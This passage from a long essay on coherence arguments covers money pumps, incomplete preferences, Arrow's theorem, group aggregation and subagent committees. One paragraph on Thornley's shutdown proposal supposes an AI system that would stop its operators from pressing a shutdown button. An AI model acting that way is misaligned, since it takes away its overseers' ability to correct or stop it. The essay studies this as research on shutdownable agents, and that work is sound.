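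Gustafsson replies that completeness is less demanding than it sounds, because a person with complete preferences needs only a disposition to rank any two options when she compares them. Similarly, a calculator can work out any sum without having every sum stored. This answers the complaint that nobody has time to rank everything, but it doesn't help the collector, who has compared the egg with the album and still has no ranking.

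### A money pump for gaps

Suppose the collector has the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album in exchange for both. If she accepts, he will then offer to give back the egg, but not the dollar, in exchange for the album. She knows about both offers from the start.

She prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), but can't compare the album (B) with either. She might trade A for B, because she doesn't prefer A to B. She might then trade B for A-minus, because she doesn't prefer B to A-minus. If she makes both trades, she has lost a dollar she could have kept by refusing to trade, so she has pursued a dominated strategy.

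The pizza eater wanted to make each of her trades, whereas the collector's preferences allow her to refuse either of hers. Thornley and Gustafsson both call a money pump like the collector's non-forcing. Gustafsson agrees that it would be a poor scheme for the dealer, who might end up only exchanging the album for the egg and a dollar.

What the collector does depends partly on how she plans ahead, and there are three standard approaches.

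If she follows naive choice, she looks at every outcome she could still reach, picks a plan that leads to an acceptable one, and takes the first step. She doesn't check beforehand whether she would stick to the plan, and at the next step she chooses in the same way. At the start she rules out A-minus because she could have A. But if she sets out to get the album, then once she has it A is no longer available, so nothing rules out A-minus and she may accept the second offer.

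Under sophisticated choice, she predicts her later choices by reasoning backwards and takes them into account now. But she can't predict whether she would accept the second offer, since she has no preference between B and A-minus. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore refuse the first offer, because accepting it could leave her with something worse than A and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to A.

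A resolute agent adopts a plan at the outset and carries it out, even if she would choose differently without it. If she plans to make one trade and keep the album, she refuses the second offer.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposes a policy that protects the collector without making her preferences complete. Under this policy, she never chooses an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she has already turned down. She can accept the first offer, but she has then turned down A, so she will refuse A-minus and keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences.

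He also proves that it never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which offers she will get, and she can predict her own later choices.

Suppose she turned down A in order to choose later between B and C. She knew she would face that choice, so B and C can't both be worse than A, or she would have taken A. If B is worse than A, the rule forbids B and she has to choose C. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But she prefers A to B, so by transitivity she would then prefer A to C, and both B and C would be worse than A, which we have already ruled out.

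An example from the discussion of *Let's look for coherence theorems* shows why foresight is needed. A woman turns down her first suitor, and every later one is worse. If she follows the rule, she must refuse them all, even if she would rather marry one of them than remain single. A woman who had known who was coming would have married the first suitor unless some later one was no worse. Real agents seldom know all their future offers, so the proof leaves open how well the rule would serve them. However, losses due to ignorance are not evidence against incomplete preferences, since someone with complete preferences could also turn down the first suitor by mistake.

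### Should past options matter?

Thornley's rule conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, a principle that most of Gustafsson's money pumps rely on. According to this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the collector has the album, she can no longer have the egg and the dollar. For Gustafsson, that lost option is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to refuse the egg alone.

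With this principle, Gustafsson can construct a money pump that forces the collector to lose money. Suppose she now has the egg and two dollars. The dealer announces that he will make up to four offers, one after another, and will leave as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays him one dollar to leave.
2. She pays him two dollars to leave.
3. She swaps the egg and both dollars for the album.
4. She swaps the egg and both dollars for the album with a torn cover.

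If she refuses all four, she keeps everything. She can't compare the album with the egg, and a couple of dollars or a torn cover doesn't change that.

She reasons backwards, starting with the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the third offer, she could therefore end up with a torn album, which is worse than an intact one, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to an intact one. To be safe, she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg alone and the intact album, and she might take either. If she refuses the first offer, she could therefore end up with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg with one dollar, or with the album, which is no better than the egg with one dollar. So she pays the dealer a dollar to leave, although she could have kept that dollar by refusing every offer.

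Under Thornley's rule, she no longer has a reason to pay the dealer to leave. By the fourth offer she would have turned down an intact album, so she would never accept a torn one. By the second she would have turned down the egg with one dollar, so she would never accept the egg alone. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the intact album or to the egg with both dollars, and neither is worse than the egg with one dollar.

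Gustafsson rejects resolute choice in all six versions that he finds in the literature. One version tells an agent to follow her plan even when she prefers to abandon it. He considers this irrational, because her present preferences already cover everything she cares about. In another, she changes her preferences to fit the plan. He answers that if she has to replace her preferences to avoid losing money, the original ones were at fault. (Someone with the pizza eater's circular preferences would need one of these remedies to refuse a trade that she wants to make.)

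Neither objection applies to the collector. She keeps the album without acting against a preference, and she still has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so Thornley's rule only breaks a tie. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if a tie-breaking rule could make it irrational to choose one of two options she doesn't rank, but he points out that such a rule would contradict Decision-Tree Separability.

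Gustafsson is also asking a different question from Thornley. He wants to know what rationality requires, while Thornley wants to know what capable artificial agents will do. Even if Gustafsson is right that the lost dollar gives the collector no reason to prefer the album, her preferences give her no reason to take the egg alone either, so she loses nothing by basing her choice on what happened earlier. He could call her irrational, but she would still avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility, which is enough to refute the first premise of the argument about AI.

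### What remains without completeness

If completeness fails, so does much of the case for the other axioms. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs all assume completeness. He also concedes that his argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument", because the person with the candy bars gets something for her money. She would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small, and the dealer would remove it.

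Two weaker conditions remain. One forbids any chain of options in which each is at least as good as the next but the last is strictly better than the first. The collector satisfies this condition, but the coffee drinker who cares only about taste does not.

The other surviving condition is a weak form of independence, which forbids outright reversals like the one in the example with $1 million and $3 million. Suppose the woman in that example has a two-stage lottery ticket. It has a two-in-three chance of reaching the second stage, where a coin toss decides whether she wins $3 million. A dealer tells her that if she gets that far, he will offer her $1 million for certain instead of the toss. She knows she would accept, so keeping the ticket amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her original one-in-three chance of $3 million. The dealer also offers to go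 away now for a dollar. She pays him, although she could have kept her original chance for nothing by refusing both offers.

This money pump requires Decision-Tree Separability but not completeness. A resolute woman could keep the ticket and refuse the million when the time came. Unlike the collector, she would have to turn down something she preferred at that moment.

### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general defence of agents with gaps. He calls an agent invulnerable if no money pump, forcing or non-forcing, can leave her with a sure loss. He assumes only that her preferences contain no chain of the kind just described, not that they are transitive. Economists call such preferences Suzumura consistent.

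His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts. In the first, which comes from Bradley, the agent discards any plan that she likes less than another available plan, and then any plan that she considers exactly as good as one she has discarded. In the second, she may pick any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than an alternative at an earlier choice. This part works much like Thornley's rule and, like his, never requires her to act against a preference.

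Petersen proves several results about agents who follow this rule:

- With naive choice, they are invulnerable when they know everything that will happen. They are also invulnerable under uncertainty, if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.
- With sophisticated choice, they are invulnerable even without that restriction. Bradley's rule alone would not be enough.
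- With resolute choice, invulnerability is nearly automatic, since such agents never carry out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

A remaining worry is that an agent who never chooses an option she likes less than one she has turned down might gradually come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Petersen imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but going to the water would have been just as acceptable. He argues that its preferences are as incomplete as before.

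The agent may also meet options that she never imagined. When she can't compare two options, her past choices can then sometimes determine which she chooses, but Petersen shows that there is a limit to this. Suppose the mule can compare any two foods and any two drinks, but no food with any drink. However many choices it faces, its choice between the best food and the best drink will always remain open.

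One critic replied that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent somehow picks a plan. From then on, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The objection matters for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to design an AI system that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. The critic feared that such a system would pick a plan on which someone presses the button, or one on which nobody does, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen answered that what is permissible at the start matters because it shows which options the agent has no preference between. This supports his claim about the agent's preferences, but the system's operators may care more about what it does after it has picked a plan.

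Another critic observed that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one can construct a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, which is often simpler. That may be a reason to expect complete preferences in practice, but it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences wastes anything. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (September 2025) and the essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (May 2026) both link to Petersen's article.

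Even if gaps are permissible, it isn't obvious how an agent with gaps should gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. The left-hand box now gives the collector the same chances of the egg and of the album as the right-hand one, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that in cases like this she is required to prefer the box with the dollar, even though, whichever way the coin fell, she can't compare what is in the two boxes. If so, an agent with gaps must still follow substantial rules about risk.

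### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Thornley thinks that an agent can avoid waste without being an expected utility maximiser. Ngo's doubt is almost the reverse, because he thinks that every agent is an expected utility maximiser if we can choose the utility function freely. He largely agrees with an earlier criticism of Yudkowsky by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

Yudkowsky's example of incoherence is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. But if the traveller cares about the route, she may have wanted a round trip and paid $150 for it.

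One response is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at each moment, but Ngo points out that no theorem requires this and that it would exclude some natural goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world might not show at any single moment whether she has succeeded, because the records could be lost or false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

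The restriction doesn't even settle the traveller's case. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is older and remembers the journey, so she isn't in the state she started from. People usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent, even though they now remember having refused. None of the axioms forbids an agent from caring a great deal about that memory.

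Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor way to predict behaviour. He prefers to talk about how goal-directed an agent is, which is plainly a matter of judgement. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had compared but stood by the broad argument.

Gustafsson tries to block this kind of escape with a rule that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But when his only options are staying at home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because he would feel like a coward if he stayed. Gustafsson allows that staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from just staying at home, so the man's preferences need not be circular. But Gustafsson doesn't allow the pizza eater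 to treat losing a penny she could have kept as a different outcome from merely having a penny less.

This gives the axioms some content again, but only by deciding what people may reasonably care about, and the argument was meant to work for any goals. In practice, it is convincing when we know roughly what an agent wants. If the traveller has told us that she only wants to be in Berkeley and to save money, we can say that she has wasted $100 or more. If a machine whose goals we don't know made the same journey, we could infer much less.

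### Why become more coherent rather than less?

Katja Grace raises a different problem, which is that an agent may have no reason to fix her preferences even if they are inconsistent and cost her money. The pizza eater ends up a penny poorer, but she was happy to make the swaps that led there. Grace asks why the lost penny should make her change her preferences, when she could just as well accept the loss because of the swaps.

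In Grace's example, someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They could sell an apple for $1 and buy one for $2, which would leave them a dollar poorer even though they consider both trades fair. Trading in the other direction would make them a dollar richer. By repeating these trades they could go from any sum of money to any other, so they are implicitly indifferent between being rich and being poor. Given that indifference, they could equally well say that it would be better to make their preferences more coherent or less coherent.

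The pizza eater would keep her penny under any consistent ranking of the toppings. This could persuade her that the trades were a mistake, even if she doesn't know which ranking to adopt, but only if she already wants a consistent one. Grace herself observes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to feel indifferent to everything, and that they tend to become more coherent over time. She was trying to explain why they do.

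Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments give us some reason to expect goal-directed AI. In the version published by her research group, AI Impacts, she names three ways they could affect an agent. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, whoever designs or selects it may have an incentive to make it more coherent, or coherent agents may have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

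Only the first of these depends on the agent's own view of her losses. *Agency and Coherence* illustrates competition with a population of replicators that have random reflexes. Some of them turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Even if they don't regard this as wasted effort, they reproduce less than rivals that spend the effort on something useful.

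However, competition can remove only the inconsistencies that cause losses. An agent who never meets anyone able to exploit her loses nothing by having circular preferences, and might waste resources by correcting them. The collector who follows Thornley's rule loses nothing even to a dealer who knows her preferences perfectly. The pressure Grace describes could therefore eliminate the pizza eater but not the collector.

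### The revision definition and the axioms

The revision definition doesn't imply the four axioms, because an agent can be coherent under it and still have incomplete preferences. The collector must drop the plan to trade twice when she sees that it would leave her with the egg and no dollar, because she would do better to keep what she has. She can then keep the egg and the dollar or trade once for the album. She prefers neither plan to the other, so the definition never requires her to switch.

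Coherence doesn't imply continuity either. A person who won't risk her life for a second candy bar may already be following the best strategy by her own standards. Nor does coherence imply independence. The woman with the lottery ticket could recognise that refusing both offers is better than paying the dealer, and stick to that strategy if she is resolute enough to refuse a certain million. If she isn't, the strategy isn't available to her, so she can pay the dollar without passing up a better strategy that she could have followed.

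Transitivity is the axiom that the definition comes closest to requiring, since a person whose preferences between whole plans form a cycle can never stop switching. But this rules out only cycles among the plans she actually compares. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates transitivity, yet if her options are one, two or three lumps of sugar, she can choose three and find nothing better to switch to.

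## Can coherent subagents form an incoherent whole?

A group can have circular preferences even if each of its members ranks the options consistently. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cath have to choose one holiday together from three trips, x, y and z:

- Ann ranks them x, y, z.
- Ben ranks them y, z, x.
- Cath ranks them z, x, y.

In a majority vote, x beats y because Ann and Cath prefer it, y beats z because Ann and Ben prefer it, and z beats x because Ben and Cath prefer it. Economists call this Condorcet's paradox.

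A travel agent could exploit the friends as the seller exploited the pizza eater. Suppose they have booked x, and the agent offers to swap x for z, then z for y, then y for x, each time for £1 per person. If they vote on each offer as it comes, and those who prefer the new option think it worth paying £1 for, every swap passes by two votes to one. They end up with x again, and each has lost £3. All three would have done better if the group had refused every offer, so the group's strategy was dominated according to every member's preferences.

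Foresight helps them about as much as it helped the pizza eater. If they know about all three offers and trading ends at the first refusal, the same backward reasoning leads Ben and Cath to vote against the second offer, and the group stops at z for £1 each. But the result still depends on the order of the votes. If the friends vote on two trips and then put the winner against the remaining one, the remaining one always wins.

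If all 216 combinations of the friends' rankings were equally likely, the chance of such a cycle would be 12 in 216, or about 6%. When a cycle does arise, the group never settles under the revision definition, because a majority always recognises another trip as better.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered methods for turning the members' rankings into a ranking for the group, and four conditions that such a method might satisfy:

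- Whatever rankings the members have, the group gets a ranking that is complete and transitive.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each member ranks those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's whatever the others want.

If a group has at least two members, a finite number of them, and at least three options, no method satisfies all four conditions.

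One proof uses the same three rankings as the holiday example. A set of members is decisive over a pair of options if the group adopts their preference whenever they share it and everyone else has the opposite preference. A preliminary step, omitted here, shows that if a set is decisive over one pair, the group adopts its members' shared preference over every pair, whatever the others prefer.

All the members together are decisive, because of the second condition. Suppose the smallest decisive set has more than one member. Split it into two parts, and let one part rank the options as Ann does, the other as Cath does, and everyone outside the set as Ben does. Both parts prefer x to y, so the group does too. Only Cath's part prefers z to y, so if the group preferred z to y, her part would be a smaller decisive set, which is impossible. The group must therefore consider y at least as good as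 z, and by transitivity it prefers x to z. But only Ann's part prefers x to z, so her part would be a smaller decisive set, which is also impossible. The smallest decisive set must therefore contain just one person, who is a dictator.

A points system avoids cycles by breaking the third condition. Suppose each friend gives two points to her favourite trip, one to the next and none to the last. Each trip gets three points, so the group is indifferent between them. Then Ben hears something bad about z and changes his ranking to y, x, z. This gives x four points, y three and z two. The group now prefers x to y, although nobody has changed their mind about how x compares with y.

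Another way to avoid the problem is to stop requiring the method to work for all possible rankings. If the friends were choosing a thermostat setting, and each preferred the closer of any two settings on the same side of her ideal, a majority vote could not produce a cycle.

A group's opinions can also contradict each other. Gilboa describes three judges who agree that a conclusion holds if and only if two premises do. Suppose a tenant has to pay for a broken boiler if and only if she caused the damage and her landlord had warned her. One judge thinks she caused it but wasn't warned. Another thinks she was warned but didn't cause it. The third thinks she was warned and caused it. A majority believes that she caused the damage and a majority believes that she was warned, but a majority also believes that she doesn't have to pay.

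Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a theorem like Arrow's about such cases in 2002. If the group has to settle each question separately, only a dictatorial method is sure to avoid contradictions. The judges could instead each assign a probability to every combination of answers, and the group could average them. Every judge is certain of the rule linking the premises to the conclusion, so the average would respect it too. But Gilboa doubts that real judges could give meaningful probabilities for all eight combinations.

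He doesn't think that groups are always worse than individuals. Students who work on a mathematics problem together usually do better than they would alone, because once one of them finds a step in the proof, the others can check it. When the members of a group have different tastes, there may be nothing comparable to check.

### Seeing a better plan and not switching

A group can also fail by reaching a result that all its members agree is worse than another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, Dan and Eve, each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they can't make binding promises. The first number in each cell is Dan's utility and the second is Eve's.

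| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| Dan cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Dan defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers would arise if each player started with 1 unit and could give it up to provide the other with 3. Whatever Eve does, Dan gets 1 more by keeping his unit, and the same is true for Eve. So they defect and get 1 each, although both know they would get 3 each if they cooperated.

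Dan and Eve are each coherent under the revision definition, because neither can switch to a better strategy of their own. As a pair, they recognise a joint strategy that is better for both but don't adopt it. Whether this makes the pair incoherent depends on whether we can treat it as an agent that chooses both moves. If it can't choose both, mutual cooperation was never available to it, just as refusing both offers was not available to the woman with the lottery ticket if she couldn't resist a guaranteed million.

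The friends on holiday lost money to the travel agent, but nobody can exploit Dan and Eve in this way. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) develops a test for whether a group can be exploited like this. In the test, an outside observer bets with the players. A player who chooses one strategy over another is assumed to accept a bet in which she receives what her chosen strategy pays and hands over what the other would have paid, given what everyone else does. The observer decides in advance how large to make each bet. An outcome is jointly coherent if the observer can't find a set of bets that makes money in that outcome and never loses money in any other.

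Suppose the observer bets only with players who cooperate. If Dan cooperates, he receives the payoff from cooperating and hands over the payoff from defecting. He loses 1 either way, because he gets 3 for 4 if Eve cooperates and 0 for 1 if she defects. The observer therefore wins 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Since the observer never loses, every outcome in which somebody cooperates is jointly incoherent. The observer can't profit from mutual defection, because a player who defects would win 1 on the corresponding bet. Mutual defection is therefore the only jointly coherent outcome, although it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

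Joint coherence permits this loss because the bets depend only on how a player's payoff changes when she alone switches strategy. If each favour were worth 300 instead of 3, each player would get 300 from mutual cooperation, but the bets would be the same. So a group can be safe from exploitation by outsiders and still forgo a gain of any size.

Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Suppose a referee draws a combination of strategies at random, with probabilities everyone knows, and privately tells each player which strategy to follow. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying. Traffic lights work like this, since a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have red, and so has no reason to stop.

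A referee can sometimes make everyone better off. In a game that the economist Robert Aumann supplied for the article, players who choose independently have only one equilibrium, which gives them 7 each. A referee who picks one of six other combinations of choices with equal probability can give them an average of 7.5 each, and neither player has a reason to disobey. But no referee can help Dan and Eve, because a player who is told to cooperate always gains 1 by defecting.

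Joint coherence rules out some combinations of choices that make sense individually. For example, two players might each choose a strategy that pays off only if that player outguesses the other. Each choice fits the player's own beliefs, but an observer can exploit the difference between those beliefs by betting with both players. Players who can't be exploited in this way behave as if they shared a single set of probabilities.

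### Adding up the members' utilities

If someone could choose for Dan and Eve together, she would need to know what the pair prefers. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows down the answer. Suppose the preferences of every member and of the group satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

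U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

If the group must also consider one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its members do, its weights can all be nonnegative. With equal weights, Dan and Eve as a pair get a utility of 6 from mutual cooperation, 4 if only one cooperates, and 2 from mutual defection. The pair's preferences are coherent, but neither player acts on them.

The friends on holiday could also avoid their cycle by adding up utilities. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

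| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cath | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The group now ranks the trips y, x, z. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the totals depend on how much the friends prefer one trip to another as well as on the order in which they rank them. But we could triple all of Cath's numbers without changing any of her preferences. The totals would then be 2.5 for x, 1.9 for y and 3.1 for z, and the group would rank the trips z, x, y. Harsanyi's theorem requires some set of weights but doesn't determine which. Danan (2022) points out in *Partial Utilitarianism* that the theorem also deals with only one set of individual preferences at a time, so the weights can change whenever a member's preferences do.

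The theorem has another consequence that not everyone accepts. Suppose a parent has one sweet and two children, and thinks it equally good to give the sweet to either child. By the independence axiom, tossing a coin for the sweet is no better than handing it to one of them. But many parents would prefer to toss the coin because it is fairer. Peter Diamond made this kind of objection to Harsanyi in 1967. On this view, the family need not satisfy the axioms even if each child does.

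### The duel

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong if they don't. Two gentlemen are thinking of fighting a duel, and either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing, which is fatal, and 0 to not fighting. Each thinks that he has an 85% chance of winning, so his expected utility from the duel is

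0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10.

They both prefer to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities will add up to 1 − 5 = −4, whereas without a duel they add up to 0.

The two men couldn't both want to fight if they agreed on the probabilities, because each needs a chance of winning of more than five in six. A group that gave both men equal weight would therefore prefer no duel, whatever probability it used. If it adopted the first man's beliefs, it would prefer the duel only if he had more than 41/42 of the weight, which would almost make him a dictator.

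Unlike Dan and Eve, the duellists are easy to exploit. An outsider could sell each of them a ticket for 80 pence that pays him £1 if he wins. Each man is 85% sure he will win, so the ticket seems like good value to him. The outsider collects £1.60, pays out £1 and keeps 60 pence, whoever wins.

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Mongin proved that the conflict is general. He required the group to maximise expected utility, using its own probabilities and utility function, and to respect its members' unanimous preferences. Under some technical conditions, which roughly require that the members' beliefs and values differ enough, the group can do this only by copying one member. Even copying fails under a stricter version of unanimity, where the group must prefer an option if one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The group violates this condition if the member it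 copies is indifferent, another member has a preference, and nobody has the opposite preference. Without the technical conditions, other solutions may exist. Mongin later observed that some writers responded by dropping the unanimity requirement, and others by dropping the requirement that the group maximise expected utility.

Gilboa and colleagues keep expected utility but limit the unanimity requirement. When every member is indifferent between two options, the group must be too, but only if everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. The men disagree about the probabilities in the duel, so the group doesn't have to endorse it. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's shared preference for the duel is no reason for the group to share it, because it arises from contradictory beliefs, but they don't claim that the duel would be wrong. Mongin calls this kind of agreement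 spurious unanimity.

This limited condition is enough to make both the group's utility function and its probabilities weighted sums of the members'. Surprisingly, it constrains even probabilities the members dispute. Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 50% chance. They are all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be too, and must also give the event a 50% chance. Now suppose Alice gives two incompatible events chances of 30% and 20%, while Bob gives them 10% and 40%. They disagree about each event, but they agree that there is a 50% chance that one or the other will happen. The group's probabilities for the two events must therefore add up to 50%. Enough constraints of this kind rule out everything except weighted sums. The theorem allows one member to have all the weight, though further conditions can prevent this.

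A more recent objection is that members may agree on a probability only because they haven't shared what they know. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that the limited condition can then force a group to follow a preference that all its members would abandon if they pooled their information. Suppose a prize is under one of four cups. Alice knows that it is under cup 1 or cup 2, and Bob knows that it is under cup 1 or cup 3. Each gives cup 1 a 50% chance, so they might both prefer a certain £60 to a bet that pays £100 if the prize is under cup 1. If they shared what they know, they could work out that the prize is under cup 1.

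Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different limit. They count a unanimous preference only if some single belief, held by everyone, would give each member a reason for it. The duellists' agreement to fight doesn't count, because no shared probability of winning would make both want to fight. A farmer who fears drought and an insurer who can bear the risk may disagree about how likely a drought is, but they could easily both want the policy at some shared probability, in which case their agreement would count.

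### Rewarding the better forecaster

Another response is to let the members bet with each other. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If they instruct it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, each expects

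0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

They both prefer this to splitting the cake, but a robot that maximised a sum of their utilities with fixed weights couldn't do it. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). The robot gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake if r is in between. The colour doesn't matter in any of these cases. Critch also shows that the robot can't give both of them an expected 27 by using the colour to break ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3.

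The robot has to change the weights when it sees the cake. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that they gave to what it has observed:

new weight of j ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observation).

If Alice and Bob begin with equal weights and the cake looks red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. Critch proves that a policy is efficient if and only if it shifts the weights like this from some starting point and judges each person's expected utility by that person's own beliefs. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

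The calculation resembles how a rational person revises her beliefs given evidence, but here the evidence changes whose goals count. Critch shows that an efficient policy behaves as if a coin toss had decided between two worlds, one where Alice's beliefs and goals are the right ones and one where Bob's are. The policy maximises expected utility across both worlds. This doesn't contradict Mongin's result, because Mongin gives the group a single utility function that doesn't depend on which world is real.

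The cake is a harmless version of the duel. Whatever its colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting it would give them 40 in total. No shared probability could make them both prefer the bet, because each would have to be more than two-thirds sure of getting the cake. Critch's efficient policy accepts such bets, but Gilboa and his colleagues see no reason for the group to endorse them. Critch has the stronger case if the members are negotiating and can refuse to take part, since each will judge the deal by their own beliefs. If the aim is to find what is good for the group as a whole, there seems little reason to count a gain that at least one member must be wrong to expect.

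Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that the bet helps only if the loser is still willing to honour the agreement once the result is known. Critch mentions other difficulties. Efficiency doesn't tell people what weights to start with, because a policy that gives one person all the weight from the start is also efficient. People may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal.

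### What a group has to give up

A group can make its preferences coherent by being less decisive. If the friends ranked one trip above another only when all three agreed, nobody could lead them round in a circle, but they would have no preference between any of the trips. (A group in which every member has a veto works in much the same way.)

The conflict between coherence and decisiveness is worse if the members themselves have preferential gaps, like the collector who can't compare the egg with the album. Danan proves that no general method can then give the group preferences that are complete and satisfy independence. He assumes that the method respects unanimous indifference, compares two options only by the members' utilities for those two, and doesn't treat every option as equally good. The group can keep independence by using many weighted sums of the members' utilities and ranking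 one option above another only if it scores higher on every sum, but this leaves gaps. Alternatively, it can judge each option by the sum that gives it the lowest score, which leaves no gaps but violates independence. Danan also suggests using the first method where it gives a ranking and the second where it doesn't.

The group could also give up equal say, but a slight inequality may not be enough. If Ann had 40 votes, Ben 35 and Cath 25, any two of them could still outvote the third, so the cycle would remain. If Ann had 51 of the 100 votes, she would win every time, and the group would be exactly as coherent as she is.

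A group that wants to be decisive and to give every member some weight may have to overrule some unanimous wishes, such as the duellists' wish to fight. Overruling them is easier to defend when the members want the same thing only because their beliefs conflict than when they also agree on the facts.

None of these sacrifices would help Dan and Eve, who already agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. They need an enforceable agreement, which would require each of them to give up the freedom to defect.

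## Can a committee in which every member has a veto be coherent?

A veto committee is a group of subagents that changes its state only if no member objects. If each of the friends choosing a holiday had a veto, no travel agent could talk them through a series of changes that led back to their first booking, but they might never be able to change that booking at all. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that any agent whose preferences contain no cycles behaves like such a committee, even if it has preferential gaps. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued that the members often have a reason to give up some of their vetoes.

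### Keeping what you have

Suppose a diner prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. He won't swap pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse. If we draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza he prefers to it, no arrow connects pepperoni with mushroom, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting pizza. Wentworth calls such preferences consistent, because an agent can be made to pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started only if its preferences contain a cycle.

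The diner treats the gap as a reason to keep what he has, so he isn't indifferent. A gap can also mean that an agent picks either option arbitrarily, and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) warns against confusing this with refusing to trade either option for the other. The difference matters for the collector with the egg and the album, because she can lose her dollar only if she picks arbitrarily.

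We could try to describe the diner with a utility function by numbering the pizzas so that every arrow leads to a higher number. Cheese could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and the pizza with both toppings 3. This numbering correctly predicts his choice whenever he has a preference, but it also implies that he would swap pepperoni for mushroom, even though he has no preference between them. Exchanging their numbers would imply the opposite swap. Wentworth calls each such numbering a weak utility function.

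### How many members does it take?

The solution is to give each numbering to one member of a two-person committee. From worst to best, one member ranks the pizzas cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both toppings. The other ranks pepperoni above mushroom but otherwise agrees. Each approves any change to a pizza he doesn't rank lower. Both therefore approve adding a topping, but the first vetoes replacing mushroom with pepperoni, and the second vetoes the reverse.

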